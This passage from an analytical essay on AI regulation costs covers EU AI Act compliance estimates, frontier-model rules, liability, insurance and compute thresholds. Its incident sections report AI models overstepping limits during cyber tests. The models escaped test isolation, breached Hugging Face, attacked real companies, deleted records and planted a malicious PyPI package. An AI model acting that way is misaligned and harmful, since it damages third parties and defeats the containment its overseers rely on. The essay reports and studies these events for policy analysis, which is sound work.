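Readers can check this against the tables in the original study. Renda and colleagues took a forecast of yearly AI investment in the EU, divided it by €170,000 to estimate the number of systems, and multiplied the result by €29,277. For 2021 to 2025, their higher forecast gives €31.3 billion. Mueller's figure is therefore what the Act would cost if every AI system in the EU were high-risk and no firm already did any of the required work. The next table changes only those two assumptions.

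| Share of systems that are high-risk | All work counted as new | Usual spending deducted |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | €1.6 billion | €1.2 billion |
| 10% | €3.1 billion | €2.4 billion |
| 15% | €4.7 billion | €3.6 billion |
| 35% | €11.0 billion | €8.5 billion |
| 100% | €31.3 billion | €24.2 billion |

Changing the share from 100% to 10% cuts the cost by nine-tenths, while deducting usual spending cuts it by less than a quarter. With the study's lower forecast of market size, the €2.4 billion falls to €1.0 billion. Depending on these assumptions, the same cost per system can produce a total of €1 billion or €31 billion.

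CEPS was right that €31 billion is not a reasonable estimate of what the Commission's proposed law would cost. The share of AI systems that would count as high-risk was much less certain. The Commission expected 5% to 15%, and Renda and colleagues assumed 10%. Mueller told Tech Monitor that this assumption was arbitrary, and that the sectors on the high-risk list make up as much as 35% of the European economy. CEPS replied that the Act covers particular uses within those sectors. In education, for example, it covers software that grades students or decides whom to admit, but not every program a school buys.

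Mueller's 35% is probably too high for that reason, but it isn't an upper limit, because companies in every sector use software to screen job applicants. Neither side had counted real systems. Even at a 35% share, the cost would be about a third of Mueller's headline figure.

The deduction for usual spending also rests on weak evidence. Renda and colleagues ranked industries by how heavily they use data and assumed that the best-prepared industry would avoid half the cost. They expected the others to catch up as they gained experience. Nobody had observed either effect, but together the two assumptions put the average saving at 36% by 2025 and lowered the estimated cost per system to €18,629.

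Mueller objected that if firms already do this work, there is less need for a law. A Commission spokesperson answered that the public's safety and rights can't depend on companies' goodwill. Both have a point. If a firm would have done the work anyway, neither the cost nor the benefit of that work is due to the law. The law's costs and benefits come from changing the behaviour of firms that would otherwise do less.

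CEPS complained that Mueller had probably reached €400,000 by just adding the highest set-up cost to the yearly cost. But Renda and colleagues had done the same addition, and gave €401,450 as the upper estimate for the first year of a company with 100 employees. Mueller wrongly applied this figure to companies with up to 50 employees, for which the study's maximum is €319,000. He overstated the maximum for a small firm by about a quarter, whereas his total for the economy was about ten times too high at the Commission's assumed share.

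The Commission left quality management systems out of its own impact assessment. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said including them would be "misleading" because most companies making AI already had them. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, therefore advise treating the Commission's assessment and the study it paid for as separate sources. Mueller fairly criticized the Commission's choice, arguing that if established firms already have quality systems, newcomers would bear the cost.

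The study's lower totals are incomplete too. Adding certification to the estimate for 10% of systems raises it from €2.4 billion to €4.4 billion over the five years, which still excludes quality management systems. Renda and colleagues call the €29,277 a yearly cost, but they count it only once per system, in the year it is developed, and elsewhere they describe it as covering the system's whole life. If the cost recurs every year, and firms kept using every system built since 2021, the cost for 2025 alone would be €3.1 billion instead of €1.1 billion, before deducting firms' usual spending.

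Later writers have often reused the 2021 figures. *The Potential Impact of the European Commission’s Proposed AI Act on SMEs*, by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, attributes the €400,000 figure to the EU's impact assessment. The consultancy Intellera (2022) built an estimate for small and medium-sized firms on the same study, so agreement between the two would not be independent confirmation.

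DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association of technology companies, more recently put the AI Act's cost at €3.3 billion a year, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. That equals the 2021 study's upper estimate for the entire world in 2025, perhaps by coincidence. The study's upper estimate for the EU was €726 million. DIGITALEUROPE's members also say their compliance costs have risen by 13% in six years. This figure is closer to a record of actual spending, but it covers all kinds of rules and comes from companies that want less regulation.

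### The delay of the high-risk duties

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and a year later for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices. Six days before the first date, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed both. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products, delays of 16 and 12 months. Other parts of the Act still apply, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat the amendment as a general pause.

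When the European Commission proposed the change in November 2025, it promised savings of up to €5 billion by 2029. According to its *Digital Package*, that figure covers changes to data and cybersecurity law as well as AI, and includes about €1.5 billion for cloud companies that would not have to renegotiate old contracts. The Commission expected lower compliance costs from the AI measures and lighter duties for 8,250 more companies, but it gave no separate figure for the delay.

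Two of the AI savings have figures. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), a critique from a Berlin think tank, reports that the Commission expected to save companies €222.75 million a year by dropping their duty to train staff in using AI. Removing a registration duty would save €100 per company, or €148,500 a year in total. The centre objects that the Commission counted the savings but not the costs. Governments would have to pay for some of the training instead, and regulators would find it harder to locate systems that owners had themselves judged exempt. A small amount of extra work for regulators would cancel out the €148,500 saved on registration.

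The 2021 figures give a rough idea of how much the delay could save one company. Suppose a company with a stand-alone system has not yet set up a quality management system, which would cost it €330,050. Postponing that payment by 16 months would save about €21,000 at an interest rate of 5%. The company would also avoid about €95,000 in running costs, for a total saving of about €116,000. It would still have to pay for the quality management system later, unless the EU changes the rules again.

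A company that finished its preparations before July 2026 has already paid its set-up costs. The Jacques Delors Centre points out that such a company may have to pay again to adapt to the new version of the rules. The delay therefore gives more help to firms that waited than to those that prepared, and firms may take the next deadline less seriously.

Critics on both sides doubt that the amendment solved much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". The Jacques Delors Centre worries about weaker protection for the public. The savings estimates do not include the cost to job applicants and borrowers of waiting another 16 months for safeguards against faulty decisions.

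### ITIF on American companies

ITIF returned to the subject in September 2026 with *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, in which Nagrath (2026) argues that the Act burdens American companies disproportionately and that this could help their Chinese competitors. American chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic. The Act's stricter rules for general-purpose models begin at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Of the 12 developers that have probably trained a model above that level, seven are American and one is European.

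These numbers show that American companies will pay most of the cost of complying with the rules for general-purpose models, but Nagrath does not estimate that cost. It may not be large relative to their sales, since a fixed cost is a smaller share of sales for companies with more customers. Chinese companies pay less in Europe mainly because they sell little there, and they would face the same duties if they won more customers.

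Nagrath also emphasizes the fines, which can reach 7% of a company's worldwide revenue. Microsoft's revenue was $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, so its maximum fine would be about $19.7 billion, more than the $13 billion a year its AI business was bringing in. But the maximum is lower for less serious violations, and a company that complies should not be fined.

Fear of a fine can create compliance costs, although the fine itself is not one. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $19.7 billion fine is an expected loss of about $20 million, and a cautious company might spend that much on extra checks or keep a product out of Europe.

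### Product rules and frontier rules

The costs look very different for the largest models. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) examined a draft of the Act that would have required developers of general-purpose models to commission outside evaluations, document their models and set up a quality management system. The Future Society, a non-profit, was campaigning for stricter rules, and its paper recommends them.

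The paper assumes that each model would need five extra staff for three months or more, at San Francisco salaries, and that it would fail its first outside evaluation and need a second. The estimated compliance cost for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is about €820,000, or 1.34% of an investment of €61 million. For one trained with 10^26 FLOP, it is about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of €2 billion. The number of staff and their pay are guesses based on interviews and job advertisements, but the paper sets them out clearly enough for a reader to change them.

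The next table compares this with the high-risk estimate for 2025, assuming that 10% of systems are high-risk. Both columns leave out work that companies would do anyway, and the high-risk column also leaves out certification and quality management systems.

| | High-risk systems in the EU | Large general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Renda and colleagues | The Future Society |
| Cost for each system or model | €18,629 | €0.8 million to €1.4 million |
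| Share of development spending | 11% | 0.07% to 1.34% |
| Number covered | About 39,000 | 10 worldwide in 2023 |
| Total | €726 million | Less than €10 million |

A large model costs at least 40 times as much to bring into compliance as a high-risk system, but there are so few large models that their total compliance cost is about a hundredth of the total for high-risk systems. Compliance takes up a much larger share of each developer's budget for high-risk systems because they are cheap to build. This supports the argument that frontier rules are affordable for the companies they cover, but not the same claim about product rules.

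However, the low percentages depend on a generous measure of investment. The Future Society included the full price of the chips, although a developer can reuse them for other models. It also included half of OpenAI's 2022 staff costs, regardless of the model's size. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, those staff costs make up two-thirds of the estimated investment.

A smaller laboratory might spend €4 million on staff and use the same hardware for ten models. Its investment in each model would then be about €6 million, and the €820,000 compliance cost would be about 14% of that, close to the burden on a high-risk product. A frontier rule therefore has a low relative cost for the developers it targets only if it doesn't also apply to smaller ones like this.

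Two US frontier rules, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require developers of the most expensive models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. By a rough calculation from The Future Society's figures, such duties might cost about €1 million for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, excluding outside evaluations. If ten developers each released two such models a year, their annual total would be about €20 million. Much of the work would satisfy both laws, so complying with both should cost far less than twice as much as complying with one.

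That figure is too high to the extent that developers already test their models and publish the results, but it would be too low if a law led a company to hold back a release. Delaying a model that cost €2 billion by one month would add about €8 million in interest at 5% a year, almost six times The Future Society's estimate for compliance.

California's rules on automated decisions are more like Europe's high-risk duties, because they apply to businesses that use software to make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. Their total cost depends mostly on how many businesses they cover. If 20,000 businesses each spent $10,000, the total would be $200 million, roughly ten times the illustrative total for the frontier laws.

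### Costs and benefits that nobody counted

Renda and colleagues left out the fees of outside lawyers and consultants because these vary widely between companies. A representative of start-ups told them that small firms rely on outside lawyers more often than large ones do, so the omission understates small firms' compliance costs.

They also don't estimate the cost of delay, although they acknowledge that companies would have to wait for certification before selling. A French computer security certification scheme, which they used as a comparison, takes about three months. If a product would have earned €200,000 a year, a three-month wait could cost its developer €50,000, nearly twice the yearly compliance cost, and customers would go without the product in the meantime.

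Products that never reach the market are even harder to include in cost estimates. Some companies told Renda and colleagues that they might avoid high-risk AI altogether. The study notes that this would lower the total compliance cost, but customers would still go without the products, as with the withdrawn transcription service.

ITIF (2021) names some of these losses, including deterred investment and entrepreneurs who leave Europe, and says its €31 billion estimate excludes them because nobody can quantify them. Mueller nevertheless predicted that the Act would reduce AI investment by €10.9 billion by 2025. If companies invest less because they are spending the money on compliance, adding that figure to the €31 billion would count that money twice.

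The cost estimates by Renda and colleagues also do not subtract the value of preventing the harms they describe, which range from biased decisions to unsafe products. The Commission accused Mueller of ignoring the rules' benefits, including greater public trust. He answered that there was no evidence that a lack of trust was holding European AI back.

Suppose one high-risk system in 20 would cause serious harm, and the duties would prevent that harm half the time. At €29,277 per system, the rules would break even if the average harm were about €1.2 million. That is a lot for a single unfair rejection by an employer, but not for a system that wrongly rejects thousands of people or a medical device that injures several patients. The other 19 systems would be false alarms, and their developers would pay most of the total compliance cost.

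It is also unknown how much of the cost would reach users. Renda and colleagues assumed that developers, the businesses that deploy AI and end users would eventually share it equally, but did not test this. The effect on prices depends heavily on how many people use the system. If a developer passed on the whole €29,277, a hiring tool that screens 10,000 applicants a year would cost about €3 more per applicant. A tool that screens only 50 would cost almost €600 more per applicant, and the employer would probably stop using it and read the applications instead.

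## Who pays when a harm is missed

The cost of complying with a safety rule appears in the developer's accounts, but much of the damage from a dangerous model does not. Someone whose computers the model breaks into has no contract with the developer, and may have to go to court and prove which model did the damage. Even a victim who wins may find that the damage exceeds everything the developer owns. Insurance may not help, because policies typically exclude catastrophic risks, according to Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

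### A firm with little to lose

Suppose a firm with $50 million in assets releases a model that has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million. The firm can't lose more than its $50 million, so it expects to pay only $0.5 million, and other people bear the remaining $99.5 million.

A safety measure that cost $1 million and halved the risk would save society $50 million on average. It would save the firm only $250,000, so the firm would lose money by adopting it. If victims could prove their case only one time in five, the firm would save just $50,000.

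The same limit distorts the decision about whether to release the model at all. If holding it back would cost $5 million, society should do so once the probability of harm exceeds 0.05%, but a firm that can lose only $50 million would prefer to release it unless the probability exceeded about 9%.

Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it has too little money to pay the damages it owes. A developer with $100 billion could pay $10 billion in damages, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it a much stronger reason to be careful, unless it moves the risky work into a subsidiary with few assets. This complicates the case for exempting small firms from safety rules, because they are the least able to pay for a disaster.

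### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already sold to customers, and a research prototype that it never meant to release. Staff had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and relied on an isolated test environment to keep them off the internet.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the isolation failed beginning on 8 July, when the models got online by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. They looked for answers to the test on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and broke into parts of its production systems between 11 and 13 July. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

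When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it did not know whose models were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The two companies established the connection to OpenAI's models on 20 July by comparing their records, and OpenAI (2026) announced it the next day. Proving the cause could have taken much longer without OpenAI's cooperation.

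Some security researchers blamed human error at OpenAI, and the technical report partly supports them. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity. Staff traced it to a test of the same kind and decided they did not need to stop the test. In early July the models' activity knocked out Artifactory, and OpenAI discovered that the models had gained administrator access. It made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, one day before the models got online through a different flaw. A longer stop would have delayed OpenAI's research, while much of the risk of continuing fell on outsiders.

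### Who cleaned up after OpenAI's models

Hugging Face closed the flaws the models had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and brought in outside specialists. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens, which left some of the work to them. It found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform.

A false alarm made the investigation harder. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company had to use GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. Hugging Face was therefore harmed by both a missed attack and a false alarm in the same week.

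OpenAI used 3 million hours of computing time on specialized chips to investigate. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) cites experts who put the cost at $4 million to $15 million, although OpenAI may have taken the time from its existing research budget.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and introduced safeguards that add about 20% to the computing needs of parts of its training. The safeguards would add $20 million to every $100 million of affected training. OpenAI said they were not a direct reaction to the breach, and it had also found that another model, Astra, posed a critical cybersecurity risk, so it would be a mistake to attribute the whole cost to this incident.

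One of the new procedures reverses the default that failed in June. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or test. OpenAI will now accept more unnecessary pauses in its own work in return for a smaller risk to others.

Hugging Face received help with the investigation and access to OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity defenders. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, also asked OpenAI to publish the full record of what the models did and to commit $100 million worth of computing power to help the Hugging Face community build defences. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, and OpenAI's announcement of the breach doesn't mention compensation. The $100 million was for a public project, so it isn't an estimate of Hugging Face's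 losses. Most of what OpenAI is known to have spent went on its own investigation and systems.

### Breaches by Claude and other models

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It found three similar incidents in July and a fourth in August, and assessed all four in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). They occurred in tests built by an outside partner, Irregular. The instructions told Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

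| Model | What it did | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Unnamed third parties |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that had a similar name to the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | The company and its users |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software | 15 systems that installed it, including one at a security company whose database the model then entered |
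| Internal research model | Broke into a company's application, then stopped after recognizing that the target was real | The company |

Anthropic tried to contact the three organizations involved in the first incidents it found. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions, so they could hardly have claimed compensation if Anthropic had not told them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company is working with them to repair the damage and does not mention payment. PyPI's own security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour.

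Both developers' first accounts were more favorable to them than their later ones. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure and did not mention the deleted records. By September, it had concluded that Claude had behaved recklessly and tended to misread evidence that its targets were real. In its first announcement, OpenAI credited its security team with discovering the unusual activity but left out the June warning. Outside reviews should help, and both companies have given METR, an independent evaluation group, access to investigate.

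Other developers had similar incidents. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, lists Meta's models among those that attacked outside systems. *The Indian Express* reported in September 2026 that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during tests.

In another case, testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A victim has more trouble establishing who should pay when a developer, a testing company and a public agency may each have contributed to the mistake. These breaches also came from the kind of testing that many safety proposals would require, so a rule that demands more tests without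 requiring them to be secure could cause some of the harm it is meant to prevent.

### Will the developers have to pay?

In September 2026, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the complaint relies on California's computer crime law and on a newer law that took effect in January. The newer law bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

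The new law removes one defence, but a plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hugging Face is not the plaintiff in the suit, which seeks a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. Such an order might protect future victims without compensating the existing one.

American states have also put pressure on OpenAI. A coalition of 15 demanded an explanation in August, according to *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Alabama later issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI broke the state's consumer protection laws, according to *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (Insurance Journal, 2026).

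The European Commission may impose a larger cost. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission's AI Office had already asked them for more information because it considered the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

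It is unclear whether the AI Act applies, because the Act exempts research and lawyers disagree about whether it covers incidents during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) also describes this disagreement. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risks. A separate question is whether the models involved exceeded the Act's compute threshold. An exemption for research is easier to defend when the research affects only the people doing it.

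The maximum fine is 3% of yearly sales, or €600 million for a company with €20 billion in sales. That is far more than the estimated cost of OpenAI's investigation. But if regulators detected and punished only one such failure in ten, the company's expected fine would be at most €60 million per failure. That might deter another breach like the one at Hugging Face, but it would be a small fraction of a €10 billion harm. Fines go to public budgets, so Hugging Face would still have to seek compensation separately.

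Punishing the two companies could discourage disclosure. Both announced their own incidents, and a developer that expects a large fine has a reason to search its records less thoroughly. Regulators could reduce this problem by imposing smaller fines for breaches that developers report promptly and much larger ones for breaches they conceal.

### What one developer's accident costs the others

OpenAI has its own reputation to protect, especially since it is preparing to sell shares to the public. But after an accident at one developer, customers and legislators may lose confidence in the whole industry. If the accident costs each of ten developers $50 million in lost sales and extra compliance work, the developer responsible bears only a tenth of the $500 million total. Trout gives this as one reason developers may spend too little on safety, and compares a possible AI disaster to the 1979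 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, which damaged the reputation of the whole nuclear industry.

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the breach as an example. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be able to throttle their AI systems. Those that had no such accident would have to comply too. Two days is very little time to estimate what the rule would cost, though the sponsors may have started work on it earlier. Even if the bill was hurried, it could still be a good one, because a reliable way to stop a dangerous model may well be worth the expense.

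### The work of fixing what AI finds

OpenAI's models found several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a product of the software company JFrog. OpenAI reported the flaws and helped JFrog reproduce them and check the repairs. JFrog still had to fix the product, and its customers have to install the updates.

The flaws existed before the models found them, and a criminal might have found them later, so JFrog and its customers gained something from the discovery. But while AI reduces the work of finding flaws, it may not reduce the work of fixing them as much. Suppose a developer's model sends 200 reports to the maintainers of a free software library, and 150 are correct. If each real flaw takes ten hours to repair and each mistaken report takes two hours to reject, the maintainers face 1,600 hours of work, or 40 weeks for one full-time employee.

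JFrog can recover such costs from paying customers, but volunteers who give their software away cannot. If they fall behind, everyone who uses the library remains exposed to known flaws. An AI developer could take on more of this burden by checking its reports before sending them, supplying tested repairs or paying the maintainers for their time. Limiting the number of reports would protect the maintainers from overload but leave more flaws for attackers to find.

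### How far liability and insurance would shift the cost

Making developers liable without proof of carelessness would help victims who can identify the model but cannot show what its developer did wrong. It would not help much when the developer has too little money to cover the damages. Compulsory insurance could help in that case, because the insurer would pay.

If the law required the firm with $50 million in assets to carry $1 billion of cover, an insurer facing a 1% risk would expect to pay $10 million and would have to charge at least that much. The $1 million safety measure that halves the risk would cut that expected payout by $5 million. The insurer could offer a discount of more than $1 million to firms that adopt the measure, or refuse to cover those that don't. Either would give the firm a reason to adopt a precaution it would otherwise reject.

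Insurance can also make a firm less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. If the insurer cannot tell whether the firm has adopted a safety measure, it cannot offer a discount for it, and the firm has even less to lose than it did without insurance. Trout describes insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, or that encouraged customers to hide information and comply only in appearance.

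Trout nevertheless thinks insurance could work for frontier AI if the law required developers to insure against catastrophes but not routine losses. A specialized insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers it covers, would monitor them. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned, because the risk would stay within the same company. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks. Such companies could benefit from a mandate, but Trout's employer did not fund the research.

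The strongest objection is that nobody knows what to charge. If the risk of a $10 billion harm were 1%, full cover would cost at least $100 million, twice the firm's total assets. If the true risk were 0.01%, a fair price would be only $1 million. An insurer that wrongly charged $100 million would put a nearly harmless firm out of business, so a measure against missed harms would have produced a false alarm. Large developers could survive the same mistake more easily. Governments may also treat insurance as a substitute for safety rules, or insurers may lobby for requirements that suit themselves.

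*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes almost the opposite bargain. Developers could volunteer for inspection by private bodies that the government authorizes and oversees. Those that met a higher standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over harm customers cause by misusing their models.

The public would give up very little by protecting the firm with $50 million in assets from lawsuits. That firm's expected liability is only $0.5 million, while inspections that reduced the risk from 1% to 0.9% would prevent $10 million of expected harm. For a developer able to pay the full $10 billion, the protection could remove $100 million of expected liability. Inspections would then have to prevent much more harm to make up for the lost incentive, and victims would bear losses that the developer could have paid. Ball's protection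 covers misuse by customers, so it might not apply to the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI was running its own test.

### From test incidents to catastrophes

The known losses from these incidents are small compared with those from the disasters that precautionary rules address. Even if the Hugging Face breach had cost $100 million, 100 such breaches would be needed to equal a $10 billion harm. Hugging Face could rebuild its machines and replace its credentials, although nobody can make stolen data private again.

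Full compensation is impossible for the most extreme harms. If an AI-assisted epidemic killed 10 million people and a regulator valued each life at $10 million, the loss would be $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output. A developer worth $1 trillion could pay 1% of that, and no insurer could cover the rest. Insurance would be useful only insofar as it made developers take precautions beforehand.

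The incidents show more about how often precautions fail than about how bad the result could be. Isolation failed at more than one developer, and OpenAI's staff let a test continue after a warning. When Anthropic recreated one type of situation in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. However, these models were running without their usual safeguards and had been told to break into something. Anthropic found no evidence that Claude had pursued any goal beyond the assigned task.

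A regulator could use such breaches as evidence about catastrophes only if it knew how often they lead to one. If one breach in 10,000 led to a $10 billion harm, the catastrophic risk would add $1 million to the expected cost of each breach, less than OpenAI spent on investigating this one. If one in 100 did, the risk would add $100 million.

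## Compute thresholds and the errors they make

A law that covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of compute uses compute as a test for danger. This test produces both false alarms and missed harms, because some very large models are harmless and some smaller ones are dangerous.

Suppose developers release 100,000 models in a year, 20 of which would cause a disaster. A compute threshold covers 200 of the models, including 18 of the dangerous ones. It misses two dangerous models and produces 182 false alarms. Those false alarms are about 0.2% of all harmless models, but 91% of the models covered.

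A threshold ten times lower might cover another 800 models, one of them dangerous. If the duties cost $1 million per model, catching that one would cost $800 million. The money would be well spent if the duties prevented a $10 billion disaster, but wasted if they only produced reports that nobody read.

### Where legislators have put the threshold

| Rule | Compute threshold (FLOP) | Money condition | What it triggers |
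|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Reports to the government on training, security and safety tests |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 | None | Technical documents, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10^25 | None | Notice to the Commission, risk assessment, incident reports and security measures |
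| EU AI Act, modified models | A third of the original model's compute | None | A provider's duties, for whoever made the modification |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | 10^26, or 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Training cost above $100 million, or $10 million for fine-tuning | A safety plan and a means of shutdown before training, yearly audits, and no release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
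| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | None for basic duties; revenue above $500 million for the rest | A report on each new model and notice of serious incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | A safety framework and incident reports, supervised by a new state office |
| Illinois's SB 315 (2026) | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Similar duties, plus independent audits |

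The European figures leave some room for adjustment. The Act sets only the 10^25 threshold, and the 10^23 and one-third figures come from guidelines that the Commission published in 2025. A developer above 10^25 can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that it considers just as capable. Europe therefore has a way to correct both kinds of error, but only after someone notices them.

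The three American state laws are very similar. New York's differed markedly from California's until an amendment signed in March 2026 aligned them, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Illinois then adopted the same scope and definitions and added audits, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by AEI, a conservative think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

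In July 2025 a California State Assembly committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million to the state's bill to avoid overburdening start-ups, and the final law raised it to $500 million. A developer that exceeds only the compute threshold still has to publish a short report on each new model. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), large developers must also update their safety framework every year and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

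### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) made the best-known case for these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can usually do more damage. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, but they can test a model's abilities only once it exists. Outsiders can check the compute figure against the number of chips and how long they ran. Because training above a threshold is expensive, the duties fall mostly on companies that can afford them.

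Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look. Other evidence should then determine what precautions those models need. With this approach, a false alarm leads to little more than an unnecessary review, while a missed harm does as much damage as ever. The formula for when to intervene therefore favors a low compute threshold, followed by a more accurate test that releases the harmless models.

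The American state laws have no such second test, so a developer that proved its model harmless would still have to publish the report. This is tolerable when the law requires a report, but it would be much harder to justify if the law required the developer to withhold the model.

Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to support a fixed threshold. Better data and training methods let small models overtake large ones. Techniques applied after training can also make a model more capable, as can extra computation while it is answering.

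One of Hooker's examples is Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model that outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B from the year before. Llama had 96% fewer parameters, but Meta trained it on about four times as much text. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter for each token of training text, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and training Llama took about 7 × 10^23. Llama therefore used about 80% less compute, so a threshold between the two figures would cover the weaker model and miss the stronger one.

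Compute thresholds are harder to set for specialized models. ESM3, a protein-design model from 2024, took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a hundredth of the general threshold in the 2023 executive order but ten times its threshold for biological models. A separate threshold for each dangerous field would reduce missed harms, but it would also cover many researchers whose work is harmless or useful, and legislators would have to know in advance which fields are dangerous.

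Hooker proposes thresholds that change with the field, and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk. Heim and Koessler also expect governments to update their thresholds and add other measures. They still disagree about how well compute indicates risk in the meantime. It works best for comparing general-purpose models from the same year, whose developers know roughly the same techniques, and gets worse the longer a legal threshold stays the same.

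### Newsom's objections to SB 1047

SB 1047 would have imposed heavier duties than any of the state laws that followed. According to the California Legislature's summary, it would have covered operators of large computing clusters as well as developers, requiring the operators to have written procedures for checking customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model.

Governor Newsom criticized the bill for both errors in his veto message. He wrote that it could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the ones it covered. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting.

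Both objections are sound, but they need different fixes. A lower threshold or a better test would catch more dangerous small models, while lighter duties would reduce the burden on harmless large ones. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which addressed only the second objection, because it had lighter duties but the same 10^26 threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy think tank, gave an early example of what the threshold might miss. The latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek appeared to fall below it, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

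SB 53's first conspicuous miss concerned which incidents must be reported. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials concluded OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face did not meet the law's reporting threshold. A lower compute threshold might not have helped. Apart from theft of a model or deception of its developer, the law mainly counts incidents in which someone is injured or a catastrophic risk materializes, and nobody was hurt. SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly and could have covered a model that acted without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

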